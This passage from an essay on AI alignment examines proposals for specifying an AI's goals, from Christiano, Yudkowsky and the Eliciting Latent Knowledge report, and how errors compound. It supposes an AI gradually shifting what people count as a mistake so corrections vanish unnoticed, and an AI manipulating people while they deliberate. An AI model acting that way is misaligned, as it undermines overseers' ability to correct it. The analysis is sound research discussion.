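Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found some theoretical support for revision. In their model, if a person can change the AI's goal at regular intervals based on how resources are currently divided, the AI produces value even when it behaves as badly as the current goal allows. But the person has to recognize what is going wrong. If advice gradually changes what people count as a mistake, the yearly correction could shrink to zero without anyone noticing.

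Treating the simulation as advice also means no longer trying to go straight to the best future. One contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* preferred this, arguing that an attempt to hit a very narrow target would probably miss. They suggested it might be wiser to improve society's ability to move toward better conditions and accept a good, stable result that isn't the best one. This makes sense if errors are large and people can correct them, but it could forgo a great deal if the simulation is accurate.

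### Settling for less than the best

Christiano's 2012 design only had to produce a goal with no obviously terrible consequences, not find the best future. This "not terrible" standard tolerates a large loss. In the example of comfort and discovery, the weight of discovery could fall from 0.5 to 0.01 and a fifth of the possible value would remain, which many people wouldn't call terrible. That allows a final error of 0.49 instead of 0.05, so each step could be about ten times less accurate. This is a surprisingly small relaxation for giving up 80% of the value.

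The standard also doesn't make omissions safe, because a weight of 0 still leaves nothing. The word "obviously" makes it a test of what critics can find, so passing doesn't show that a goal is good. Critics could all miss a terrible consequence that only a superintelligence would discover.

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal says the AI should act only where the extrapolation converges, meaning that its predictions of what people would want have little spread. If 99 out of 100 simulated reflections condemn torture but they split evenly on how large the population should be, the AI would prevent torture and let people decide the population size themselves. The rule gives up whatever the AI might have achieved on questions where people are truly undecided, which may include many of those that determine most of the future's value.

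Random errors only make the AI more cautious under this rule, but errors that every run shares go unnoticed. The AI could then mistake a model's own prior, or an attractor like the one in Claude Opus 4's conversations, for the person's settled view and act on it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, gives a later formulation that tries to avoid simulating people in conditions no human has experienced. It considers people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, rather than a person alone with an enormous computer. A person today picks which of their possible near-future selves they would trust to decide for them. That self does the same, and someone much later in the chain judges which outcomes are good. The AI has to predict people who resemble those it knows, and each person has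 to judge only someone slightly different from themselves.

This gives up the exactness of the 2012 design, in which a definite program determined the goal. It also gives up isolation, because an AI that protects people while they deliberate has many opportunities to influence them. The later people in the chain may live in worlds that the AI considers improbable, where its predictions are poor. They may also have a selfish reason to hide a mistake, because if they admit that something went wrong on the way to their world, the AI should choose a different future, and they would never exist.

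Small losses can still accumulate along the chain. Christiano has sketched a way to measure them, in which each person estimates how much of what they value is lost when the next person takes over, and the AI multiplies the remaining shares to get a score. One brief act of manipulation could bring the score close to zero, which gives the AI a reason to prevent it. But a loss of one part in 10,000 would be too small for most people to notice from one day to the next. If each person accepted that loss at a daily handover, only about a third of what the first person valued would remain after thirty years.
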